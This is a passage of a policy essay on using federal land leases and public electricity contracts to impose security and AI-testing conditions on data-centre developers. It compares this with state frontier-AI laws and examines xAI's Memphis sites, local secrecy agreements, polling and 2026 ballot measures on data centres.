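| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not among the general lease terms or possible mandatory clauses |
| Ownership | Report investors and exclude risky ones | Majority American ownership and control, with reviews throughout the lease |
| Security | Named standards, including for model weights | The department's security requirements for construction, and no use that harms site security |
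| Power | New clean power to match use hour by hour | New generation, or a plan to work with someone building it |
| Removal | Company pays | Company pays and posts a bond |

The ownership rules are the best developed. A company has to update its disclosures within 15 business days of learning that they are out of date. The possible mandatory clauses would also require advance notice of new directors, of loans from a "foreign country of concern," and of equipment that suppliers in such a country could access remotely. The department can end the lease or demand that a particular person or firm leave the project. The company can't appeal the result of a security review. Officials may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency.

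These rules are practical because the evidence they require is ordinary business paperwork and the department has reviewed such risks for years. They protect the site from foreign influence but do not address what an American company might build there.

The conditions are also in the lease, not the power contract. The Oak Ridge offer covers only land, and the city utility would deliver electricity from TVA, so one federal body would be the landlord and another would supply the power. A landlord is probably better placed to check on a tenant, because its staff have a right to enter the site, while a utility's access normally ends at the meter.

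Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that in August 2026 the Department of Energy turned down the Oak Ridge proposals, at least for now, to concentrate on leases in Ohio and Kentucky. At Paducah, Kentucky, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to run a 1.8 GW campus. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes 2 GW of new gas plants and two cooperatives that would sell the power, one of which, Big Rivers, used to supply the Kentucky smelters. State regulators still have to approve the power contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes a similar plan for a 1 GW center in South Carolina, whose lease is still being negotiated. Both announcements promise to protect electricity customers,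 but neither includes a commitment to test AI models.

The companies that hold these leases may not be the ones that train models. At the Portsmouth site in Ohio, SB Energy is the developer and OpenAI will be the tenant. The campus could grow to 8 GW, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (2026), and OpenAI's lease is for 20 years, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. A testing duty that bound only the developer would not cover a tenant that trains models.

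The Oak Ridge terms offer a way around this problem. The department must approve any sublease, so it could refuse a tenant that would not accept testing. It will also remain nearby for a long time at Paducah, where ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the cleanup is expected to last until 2065.

Local governments have asked for things that are much easier to check. Pike County (2026), which includes the Portsmouth site, has proposed exempting each building from property tax in exchange for payments from the company. The company would pay $120 million by September 2029 whether or not any building is running, then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years. The county treasurer could confirm the payments from a bank statement.

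British Columbia does not score applicants on AI safety. Outside the United States, security conditions on AI sites have come mainly through chip sales. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can apply to a site even if its electricity supplier has no interest in oversight.

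### Why chips are easier to govern than electricity

Compute governance is the idea that governments can oversee AI through its physical inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential version, argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas advanced computing requires scarce hardware in large buildings. A government could track this hardware to see who is training powerful models, direct it towards useful work, and enforce rules by denying access to it.

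Their argument depends on four properties of computing power, mostly of the chips. Electricity shares some of them.

| Property | Advanced chips | Electricity for a large site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | Tens of thousands of chips need a large building with heavy cooling | Substations and lines are visible, and the utility knows the load |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse to supply them, and a buyer cannot make its own | A utility can refuse, but a company can generate its own |
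| Quantifiable | Chip counts and speeds give a good estimate of computing capacity | Meters are exact about energy but not about computing |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies design and make them | The United States alone has about 3,000 utilities |

Large electricity loads are relatively easy to detect. A company can hide a chip order behind a subsidiary more easily than it can hide a 500 MW substation. Epoch AI, a research group, already estimates the capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and permits. A public utility knows about a site years before it opens, because the developer has to ask for power, so it could warn a regulator early even if it never attached conditions to that power.

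The case for control is much weaker. A government can restrict advanced chips through a few manufacturers, but a company denied power by one utility has thousands of other possible suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that careless controls on computing could invade privacy and concentrate power in the government's hands. The danger is worse with electricity because everyone depends on it. If officials could cut off a customer's electricity because of how it uses its computers, they could use that authority against a newspaper or a political group.

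### What a power meter can show

California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a chip uses 1.5 kW and completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and 104,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.

| Site's average use | Time needed to reach the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 10 aMW | 14 months |
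| 100 aMW | 43 days |
| 800 aMW (a one-gigawatt site at 80 percent) | 5 days |

A utility can therefore use a meter to rule out some training runs. With these chips, a site that used 20,000 megawatt-hours in a year could not have trained such a model by itself. But newer chips that did three times as much computing with the same energy would cut each time by two-thirds, so the utility would need an up-to-date chip inventory to interpret its readings.

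The utility can also check the company's chip inventory and the site's meter readings against each other. If a company reports 20,000 chips, the site should draw about 30 MW. If it draws 90 MW, the inventory is wrong or the company is running other equipment, and the utility can ask for an explanation.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A fast meter might reveal a large training run by its sudden swings in demand, since demand at a site that answers users' questions tends to follow the time of day. But operators already smooth out those swings for the grid's benefit, and modern training includes long stretches in which the model generates answers, much as it does for users. A company can also split one run among several campuses served by different utilities.

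An electricity meter can't show which model a site trained, what the model can do, which safety tests it passed or who can copy it. Finding this out requires access to the model and to the company's staff and records. A public power seller could help whoever has that access by reporting how much energy the site used.

### Where a company could go instead

A power seller has the most leverage before it signs, when the buyer cares more about getting power soon than about its price. At the Hawesville rent, connecting a 100 MW site a year early is worth about $237 million to the developer before subtracting its costs, so it might readily accept an inspection clause that cost a few million dollars a year. An AI company would worry more about a clause that let outsiders delay the release of a model, since a month's delay could cost it far more than its electricity.

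Each alternative supplier reduces what the seller can ask for.

| Alternative | What the company gives up | Who could still set conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another public utility | Its place in the first utility's queue | The second utility, if it wants to |
| A private utility | Little, if capacity is available | State regulators |
| Gas plants on site | Money, and time spent waiting for turbines | Air-quality and land-use officials, and the utility if the site wants backup |
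| A fully isolated power system | Any connection to the grid, even for emergencies | State and local permitting officials |
| Another country | American land and possibly easy access to American chips | Export officials and the host government |

On-site gas is the most important of these because it can be built in public power territory without the utility's help. Sites often need spare capacity. The South Carolina plan, for example, pairs one gigawatt of data center with about two gigawatts of generation. At $2,500 per kilowatt, two gigawatts would cost $5 billion, or about a tenth of the cost of the data center. A company might pay that much to avoid terms that threatened its release schedule.

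The Memphis, Tennessee, site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that a public seller may have little ability to stop AI training by withholding electricity. The company began training there in 2024, using portable gas turbines because the local public utility could not yet supply enough power. TVA's board approved 150 MW that November, when the site was already running. A refusal would have made the company burn more gas but would not have stopped the training. Health officials did have a say, because the company needed an air permit for the turbines.

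Long waits for turbines limit this option, and isolation from the grid is another drawback. The DATA Act, a bill in Congress, would exempt new power systems from most federal electricity regulation if they served only new customers and stayed physically separate from the grid. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, and a House version followed in April 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Nick Begich's *Congressman Begich Leads Legislation to Lower Energy Costs* (2026).

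Foley Hoag's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* explains that an isolated system would lose its exemption as soon as it connected to the grid, even for backup. To stay exempt, a company would have to own enough spare plants to cover every breakdown. A company that wanted backup from a public utility would have to negotiate for it, so the utility would keep some leverage. The bill would leave state and local permits in place.

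Encouraging companies to bring their own generation, as the Energy Department and Bonneville both do, protects household bills but weakens oversight through power contracts, because those companies need the public seller less. A government that wants both would do better to put safety conditions in a law, a permit or a land lease, which a company cannot avoid by buying turbines.

Common terms would help public sellers as well. Bonneville's large-load rule applies to more than a hundred utilities because Congress wrote it into the 1980 Act, so a factory cannot avoid it by moving among them. A county that demanded model testing on its own would lack that protection and might lose the project.

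### Legal limits on a power seller

Bonneville can use only the powers Congress has given it, and none of its purposes concerns AI. The Ninth Circuit rejected its payments to the smelters because saving jobs was not a business reason, and a judge could decide that preventing dangerous AI is not one either. Bonneville also has little chance to add conditions, because it cannot sell directly to an AI company and its new contracts with utilities already run to 2044. Congress could change this with a short amendment that named the condition and the agency that would check it.

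Local utilities likewise get their powers from state law. The Washington Supreme Court voided utilities' promises to pay for two nuclear plants because the signers had lacked authority to make them. An AI clause that exceeded a district's powers could also be void, and the district might not find out until it tried to enforce the clause. A court upheld Grant County's higher rate for risky industries because the rate concerned the district's own finances. The same reasoning would support requiring a security deposit from an AI company, but it would not clearly support requiring tests of whether the company's models can help with biological weapons.

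Alaska ran into a further limit when it sold state timber at a reduced price on the condition that buyers process it in the state. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a company that wanted to export the logs. Four justices reasoned that a state may choose the terms on which it sells a resource but may not use the sale to regulate what the buyer later does in a different market. A safety rule that treated every company alike would be easier to defend than Alaska's rule, which favored in-state sawmills. But a contract for electricity in one county that controlled the release of software worldwide would invite the same objection.

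Contract law is another obstacle, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty much larger than the loss the seller could reasonably expect. A utility loses very little money if a customer skips a safety test, so a court might strike down a $100 million penalty. The utility would have a stronger legal position if it required the test before supplying more power, because it would be withholding something it had not yet promised.

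### Who judges, and who would cut the power

Power agencies employ hydrologists, engineers and traders, few of whom could judge an AI company's safety tests. A board that relied on the company's own summary would gain little except the appearance of oversight. It could instead require a certificate from an expert body, just as many utilities will not switch on a house's power until an electrical inspector has approved the wiring. The most obvious federal candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. The utility would need the center's agreement first, because a contract between the utility and the company cannot oblige the center to test anything.

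Cutting the power is usually the worst penalty. In July 2024, a power line fault in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup supplies, and the grid suddenly lost 1,500 MW of demand. Operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the system stable. A planned shutdown would be safer, but it would still interrupt all the site's customers, including hospitals or companies uninvolved in the dispute. It also would not remove a dangerous model the company had already trained, because staff could copy the file and run it elsewhere.

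Stopping deliveries would also hurt the utility's other customers. Suppose the district described earlier, with 60 aMW of ordinary demand, sells 100 aMW to an AI site at $111 per megawatt-hour and then stops deliveries for a month. If it resells the power at $50, it loses about $4.5 million, or roughly $100 for each megawatt-hour its other customers use that month. A contract could require the company to keep paying during a suspension, in which case the district would lose money only if the company refused. Few elected commissioners would risk a fight over that money to punish a missed safety report.

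Smaller penalties are more believable, but they have to be large compared with the company's costs to work. A surcharge of $20 per megawatt-hour on a 100 aMW site comes to $17.5 million a year. At a depreciation rate of $7 billion a year per gigawatt, the site's chips lose about $1.9 million in value each day, so a company would rather pay the surcharge for a year than leave them idle for ten days.

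Refusing power for the next stage of a project would matter more. Developers build large campuses in phases, and the plan at Portsmouth has up to 17 buildings. A seller could promise power for the first three and make the rest depend on passing inspections, which would preserve some of the leverage it normally loses after construction. The company's lenders would dislike the uncertainty, but they would probably accept an objective test, such as a current certificate, more readily than a clause that left the decision to the board.

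The seller's need for revenue is harder to fix. It ended J.D. Ross's jobs test, which was simpler than anything AI oversight would require, and it gives a district that depends on one site for most of its sales a strong reason to overlook a violation. An outside inspector who reports publicly and is not paid by the utility would make violations harder for a board to overlook.

### Regulating the developer directly

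Three states have passed laws that regulate AI developers directly. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, described the Illinois law in July 2026 as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers.

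| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Condition in a power contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Developers of the most advanced models | Large developers of such models | Large developers of such models | Whoever signs for the power |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Whatever the parties agree |
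| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Set by the law | Only if the contract requires them |
| Main penalty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Set by the law | Loss of deposit, expansion or supply |

The laws have a large advantage over power contracts because a company cannot escape them by moving its data center. They cover a developer that does business in California wherever it trains its models, whether it buys power from a dam or burns its own gas. The duties also apply to the company that builds the model rather than its landlord, and state officials have clear authority to enforce them.

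Their fines are small, however, compared with the value of the chips at a one-gigawatt site, which falls by $1 million about every 75 minutes. The laws rely more on publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of further legal action. They also leave developers to describe much of their own work, and none of the three requires a state permit before a company starts a training run. The states also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

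A power contract is a poor substitute for these laws, but it could supply evidence for enforcing them. A public utility could require a site's operator to keep an accurate chip inventory, allow inspections and share its energy records with an auditor working under a state law. The utility would only have to measure electricity and keep records, which it already does well. If the records showed that a site had used 300,000 megawatt-hours when the developer had reported no large training run there, the auditor would have a reason to ask how the chips were being used.

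## Who decides, and who can object

A public seller gets deposits, exit fees or inspections from an AI company only if the people who approve the contract insist on them. Residents can influence some of those people much more easily than others.

| Decision-maker | Who chooses them | How a resident can object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioners of a public utility district | Voters in the district | Speak at meetings, request records, vote, sue |
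| Directors of a cooperative | Its customers, who also own it | Vote or run for the board |
| Bonneville's administrator | The US energy secretary | Comment in writing, join a rate case, sue |
| Board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Speak at a listening session, write to senators |
| Energy minister of a Canadian province | The premier | Vote in the next general election |

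Public utility district commissioners in Washington State are the easiest to reach. Each district has three or five, and state law requires them to meet and vote in public. A resident can speak before they set a rate and can request the contract under the public records law. But commissioners may serve six-year terms, and a new board takes over the contracts the old one signed.

Each member of a cooperative has one vote, so a data center that buys most of the power has no more votes than a household. Few members vote. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local ownership, reported in 2016 that turnout was below 10 percent at more than 70 percent of cooperatives. Open-meeting and public-records laws often don't apply to cooperatives because they are private bodies. Some states add oversight. Kentucky's utility commission, for example, reviewed the power contract for the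 Hawesville site.

Northwest voters don't elect Bonneville's administrator, but Congress set a detailed procedure for changing the agency's rates. Bonneville must publish the proposal and its reasons. Customers and other parties then file testimony before a hearing officer, cross-examine Bonneville's witnesses and respond to one another. The administrator must base the decision on that record and explain it in writing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission checks that the rates will cover costs, and opponents have 90 days to sue in the Ninth Circuit. Contracts usually go through a lighter process of notice, written comments and a published decision.

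TVA serves parts of seven states, and its customers elect none of its nine board members. No state commission reviews its rates, and courts have mostly declined to review them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed enough members to leave the board without a quorum, and it could not adopt new policies until the Senate confirmed four more that December.

Provincial ministers can decide fastest. A Quebec resident who dislikes the minister's choice of factories can vote against the government, but that election will also be about many other issues.

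### What open process achieved with the smelters

The cash payments that Bonneville offered the smelters for 2007 to 2011 are a good test of its procedure, because most of the paperwork is public. Bonneville asked for views in February 2005. It reports that it received almost 100 written comments and that about 100 people came to its forum. It published a draft contract on November 28 and took comments until January 4, 2006. Anyone could read the terms before the companies signed, including Bonneville's right to audit a smelter's power purchases and a rule that payments could not exceed what the smelter paid for power.

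In January, Bonneville agreed to several commenters' request that it settle the payments as part of a wider review of its spending. It rejected the Public Power Council's proposal to adjust the payments when Bonneville's own costs changed, because a smelter could not plan around such adjustments. The ceiling stayed at $59 million a year. One clear change from the draft to the final contracts was a lower minimum level of operation, which helped the companies.

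Utilities achieved more by suing. Their cases ended the cash payments and led Bonneville to weigh the cost of each later sale against its benefits. The published record helped them because it showed the judges how Bonneville had calculated the payments and what it had failed to consider.

Very few of the people who would pay took part directly. Of the ten parties that commented on the draft smelter contract by the deadline, nine were utilities, associations or smelter companies, and one was a private citizen. Households depended on their utilities to object for them, which worked because the utilities wanted lower rates too. It would work less well where the utility wants the new customer. Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which now sells most of its power to data centers, told Bonneville in 2006 that it supported "some amount of help" for the smelters, though less than $59 million.

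An open process also failed to stop the most expensive clause in the 1995 smelter contracts, the resale option. Bonneville's published decision set out the option but also included a forecast of cheap surplus power, so other customers had little reason to oppose the clause that Kaiser later used.

Public comment works best on costs that people can see. A seller could make hidden costs easier to spot by publishing what each contract clause would cost at several power prices, including unlikely ones. For the 1995 contracts, one line for power at $250 per megawatt-hour would have shown how much a smelter could gain by reselling its power.

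### xAI in Memphis

The approvals for xAI's computing sites in Memphis, Tennessee, gave residents much less opportunity to object. The city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, buys its power from TVA. The mayor appoints the utility's board, and the city council confirms the members. TVA's own board must approve any new load above 100 MW.

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced the first site in June 2024. Council members learned of it at about the same time as the public, and xAI started training there within two months. The site was already running, partly on gas turbines, when TVA's board voted on its power supply that November, so the main question left was how to power it. The county health department did not issue a permit for turbines at the site until July 2025.

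xAI put its second site, Colossus 2, in Memphis too, but built the main power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, describes how Mississippi let the company run turbines there for up to a year without air permits, on the grounds that they were portable. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 and called the site an unpermitted power plant. By July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Neighbors complained of a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall did little to reduce.

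Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026 and made it part of its SpaceXAI division. Soon after SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, the Justice Department moved to join the NAACP case on the company's side, arguing that shutting down the power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. An official from the Pentagon, a customer of the company, told the court that the company's chatbot, Grok, was one of four proprietary models that could support national-security work.

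In June, Sells (2026) reported in *Tensions Between Council and Mayor's Office Emerge in Committee Hearing on xAI* that council members also wanted clarity about a water treatment plant the company had promised to build.

On August 20, 2026, TVA's board met in Memphis and approved a series of actions that TVA (2026) said would protect consumers. At that meeting, the board approved power for MZX Tech LLC, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 land. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), which relies on the Memphis Commercial Appeal, reports that the board said only that the load was more than 100 MW and did not disclose the terms. The company will pay a new, 10 percent higher rate for data centers above 5 MW and will build the lines and transformers itself.

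The published figures don't add up to a clear account of how much power the sites use or will use.

| Date | Supply | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | TVA approval for the first site | 150 MW |
| July 2026 | Capacity of the Southaven turbines | About 1,775 MW |
| August 2026 | City utility's supply to both Memphis sites | Less than 160 MW |
| August 20, 2026 | TVA approval for Colossus 2 | More than 100 MW |
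| November 29, 2026 | Musk's post about the new TVA connection | "Almost a gigawatt" of additional power |

"More than 100 MW" could mean 101 MW or 1,000 MW. A resident needs the exact figure and the contract's exit terms to estimate how much TVA's other customers could lose if the company left. Musk's figure may be right, but TVA has not confirmed it.

The public learned about the site's battery in a similar way. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* reported that company and utility executives had called it the nation's biggest but given few details. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container.

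SpaceXAI will buy the new power straight from TVA, as the smelters bought theirs from Bonneville, so the city utility is no longer a party to the main contract. The city still controls some land use. On October 20 its leaders rejected an 18-month pause on new data centers (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*). Two weeks earlier, a meeting on the issue had led to protests and a fist fight at City Hall.

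The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* confirmed the connection on November 30 and reported TVA's view that it should not affect Memphis rates. The lines may well have no effect, since the company is paying for them, but the effect of generation costs is harder to judge without seeing the contract.

The new supply should help the people living near the turbines. The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall* reports that the company expected to cut the number at Southaven to 21 in early December and 12 by the end of the year. If TVA had refused, more of them would probably have kept running. But the relief may not last. Mississippi has upheld an air permit for 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity, and Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported in November that Musk had announced two more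 buildings there.

### Nondisclosure agreements and shell companies

In Memphis, the developer's name was widely known before the TVA vote, even though the approval went to MZX Tech. Elsewhere, residents may not know who the developer is. Developers often buy land through a shell company, a legal entity with no business of its own and a name that doesn't identify them. They may also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, promising to keep the buyer's identity and plans secret during negotiations.

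These agreements are common in the places where researchers have counted them. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined had signed one. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so its officials may be more accustomed to such requests, and the figure should not be generalized to the whole country.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a trillion-dollar company is buying. Competitors could work out where the company plans to expand. A developer comparing five counties also does not want to start political fights in the four it will not choose. Some details, such as the layout of electrical equipment, remain security-sensitive even after construction.

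Most of those reasons for secrecy expire. Once a company holds an option on the land, publicity cannot raise its price, yet confidentiality agreements can continue through the votes on zoning, taxes and power. Officials then know things their constituents do not, and opponents have a few weeks to study a deal that the company has spent a year preparing.

In 2021 The Dalles, Oregon, a former smelter town, sued to stop The Oregonian from getting records of how much water Google's data centers used, because it treated the figures as the company's trade secret. The city settled the next year and released the records, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. By contrast, Bonneville had published the megawatts it allocated to each smelter, including the two owned by Golden Northwest.

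Legislators have begun to respond. For the 2026 sessions, members in Florida and Wisconsin introduced bills to restrict local officials' agreements with data center companies. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal, in *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, proposed a national disclosure rule for private data centers of 20 MW or more. Their bill would make public:

- land purchases and leases for data centers, and any related deals with governments
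- agreements with utilities, including discounts and an estimate of what each saves the company
- expected electricity and water use for the first year and the five after it

The disclosure rule would cover public utilities as well as private ones. It would not ban nondisclosure agreements, but they could conceal much less. The same bill would also require new data centers to get all their power from outside the grid, with fines of at least $1 million a day. That requirement would end public power sales to new AI sites, so a legislator who only wants openness might prefer the disclosure section on its own.

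A public utility can do much of this without a new law. Its board could agree to keep a buyer's name confidential until the buyer has secured its land, then publish the full contract a month or two before voting, removing only sensitive engineering details.

### Polls and ballots

Opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reported that 71 percent of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Moen (2026), in *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public*, reported that 75 percent opposed one in their community in a Heatmap survey from earlier that year.

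Other pollsters found less opposition, but those that had asked before saw it move in the same direction. The polls are YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

| Poll, 2026 | Where the data center would be | Opposed | Earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
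| Heatmap, reported in August | In the respondent's community | 75% | |
| YouGov, August | In the respondent's community | Nearly two-thirds | |
| Heatmap, October | Near home | 71% | 42% in 2025 |
| POLITICO, October | Within three miles of home | 50% | 28% in January |
| Rasmussen, November | Locally | 57% | |

The pollsters asked different questions of different samples, which probably explains much of the gap between 50 and 75 percent. The polls suggest that at least half of Americans would object.

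*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) gives some idea why. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults that summer. Half thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent in January, and 49 percent thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, up from 30 percent. Only 24 percent thought they were mostly bad for local jobs, and 21 percent for tax revenue. Developers who stress jobs and taxes are therefore addressing less common concerns than energy costs and quality of life.

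Offering money doesn't seem to change many minds. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that most of the 2,500 registered voters it polled in October would refuse any one-time payment to accept a data center nearby. Among those who would take the money, the median figure was about $10,000. A developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, that amount, and some compared it to a bribe. Still, people may respond to a real offer differently than they do to a poll.

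Voters had a more direct say on November 3. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers and found that voters sided against data centers on 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have favored development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

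The count reflects places with an active fight more than the whole country. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. At least nine were advisory. Speakers at public meetings are even less representative, because they choose to come. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of local meetings in which 90 percent of comments were negative. Still, it is hard to explain 40 losses in 41 contests by the choice of towns alone, especially since many of the defeated measures had asked voters to support development.

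Most of these measures concern land rather than electricity, but two resemble the terms of a power contract. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers of very large data centers that seek certain tax incentives. Grove City, Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

### Should a town be able to refuse?

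The argument against local vetoes is that a town weighs the harm to itself but ignores the benefits to everyone else. A model trained in one county may be useful to hundreds of millions of people, and in its filing in the Southaven case the Justice Department treats a single power plant as a national concern. If each town refuses for sensible reasons, the country could end up with too few sites, or with all of them in places too poor or too badly organized to object. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act reflects part of this reasoning by speeding up federal permits. When the Senate passed it 62 to 33, Edwards reported the Sierra Club's objection that it "strips away power from communities and Tribes."

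The argument for local control is that the people near a site bear costs that nobody has offered to cover. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, told Gaffney that she did not think her family could afford to move. An outside official who overrides such objections does not bear the consequences of being wrong. Local refusals have also not stopped the industry so far, because companies have turned to other towns, other utilities or their own gas turbines.

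Developers could afford to pay far more for consent than they usually do. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Paying $10,000 to each of Klickitat County's 24,000 residents would cost $240 million, less than a quarter of one year's revenue from a 100 MW site. But the payments would not reduce turbine noise, and the nearest households would still bear most of it even if a majority voted to accept the money.

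The burdens also fall on people who have no vote in the place that decides. Memphis hosts the computers, Southaven has the turbines, and customers in seven states share the risk in TVA's contract. A Memphis veto would have protected neither Southaven's residents nor TVA's customers elsewhere. It makes more sense to match each decision to the people it affects, with the town deciding on land and noise, the utility's customers on the power contract, and state air regulators on pollution that crosses city limits.

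In rare cases, the country needs a project that no town will accept. During the Second World War, the federal government financed smelters, so taxpayers carried much of the risk that demand would vanish after the war. If Congress decides that an AI site matters as much, it could finance the site and debate the cost in public, instead of leaving a county's electricity customers to cover it under a contract they can't read.
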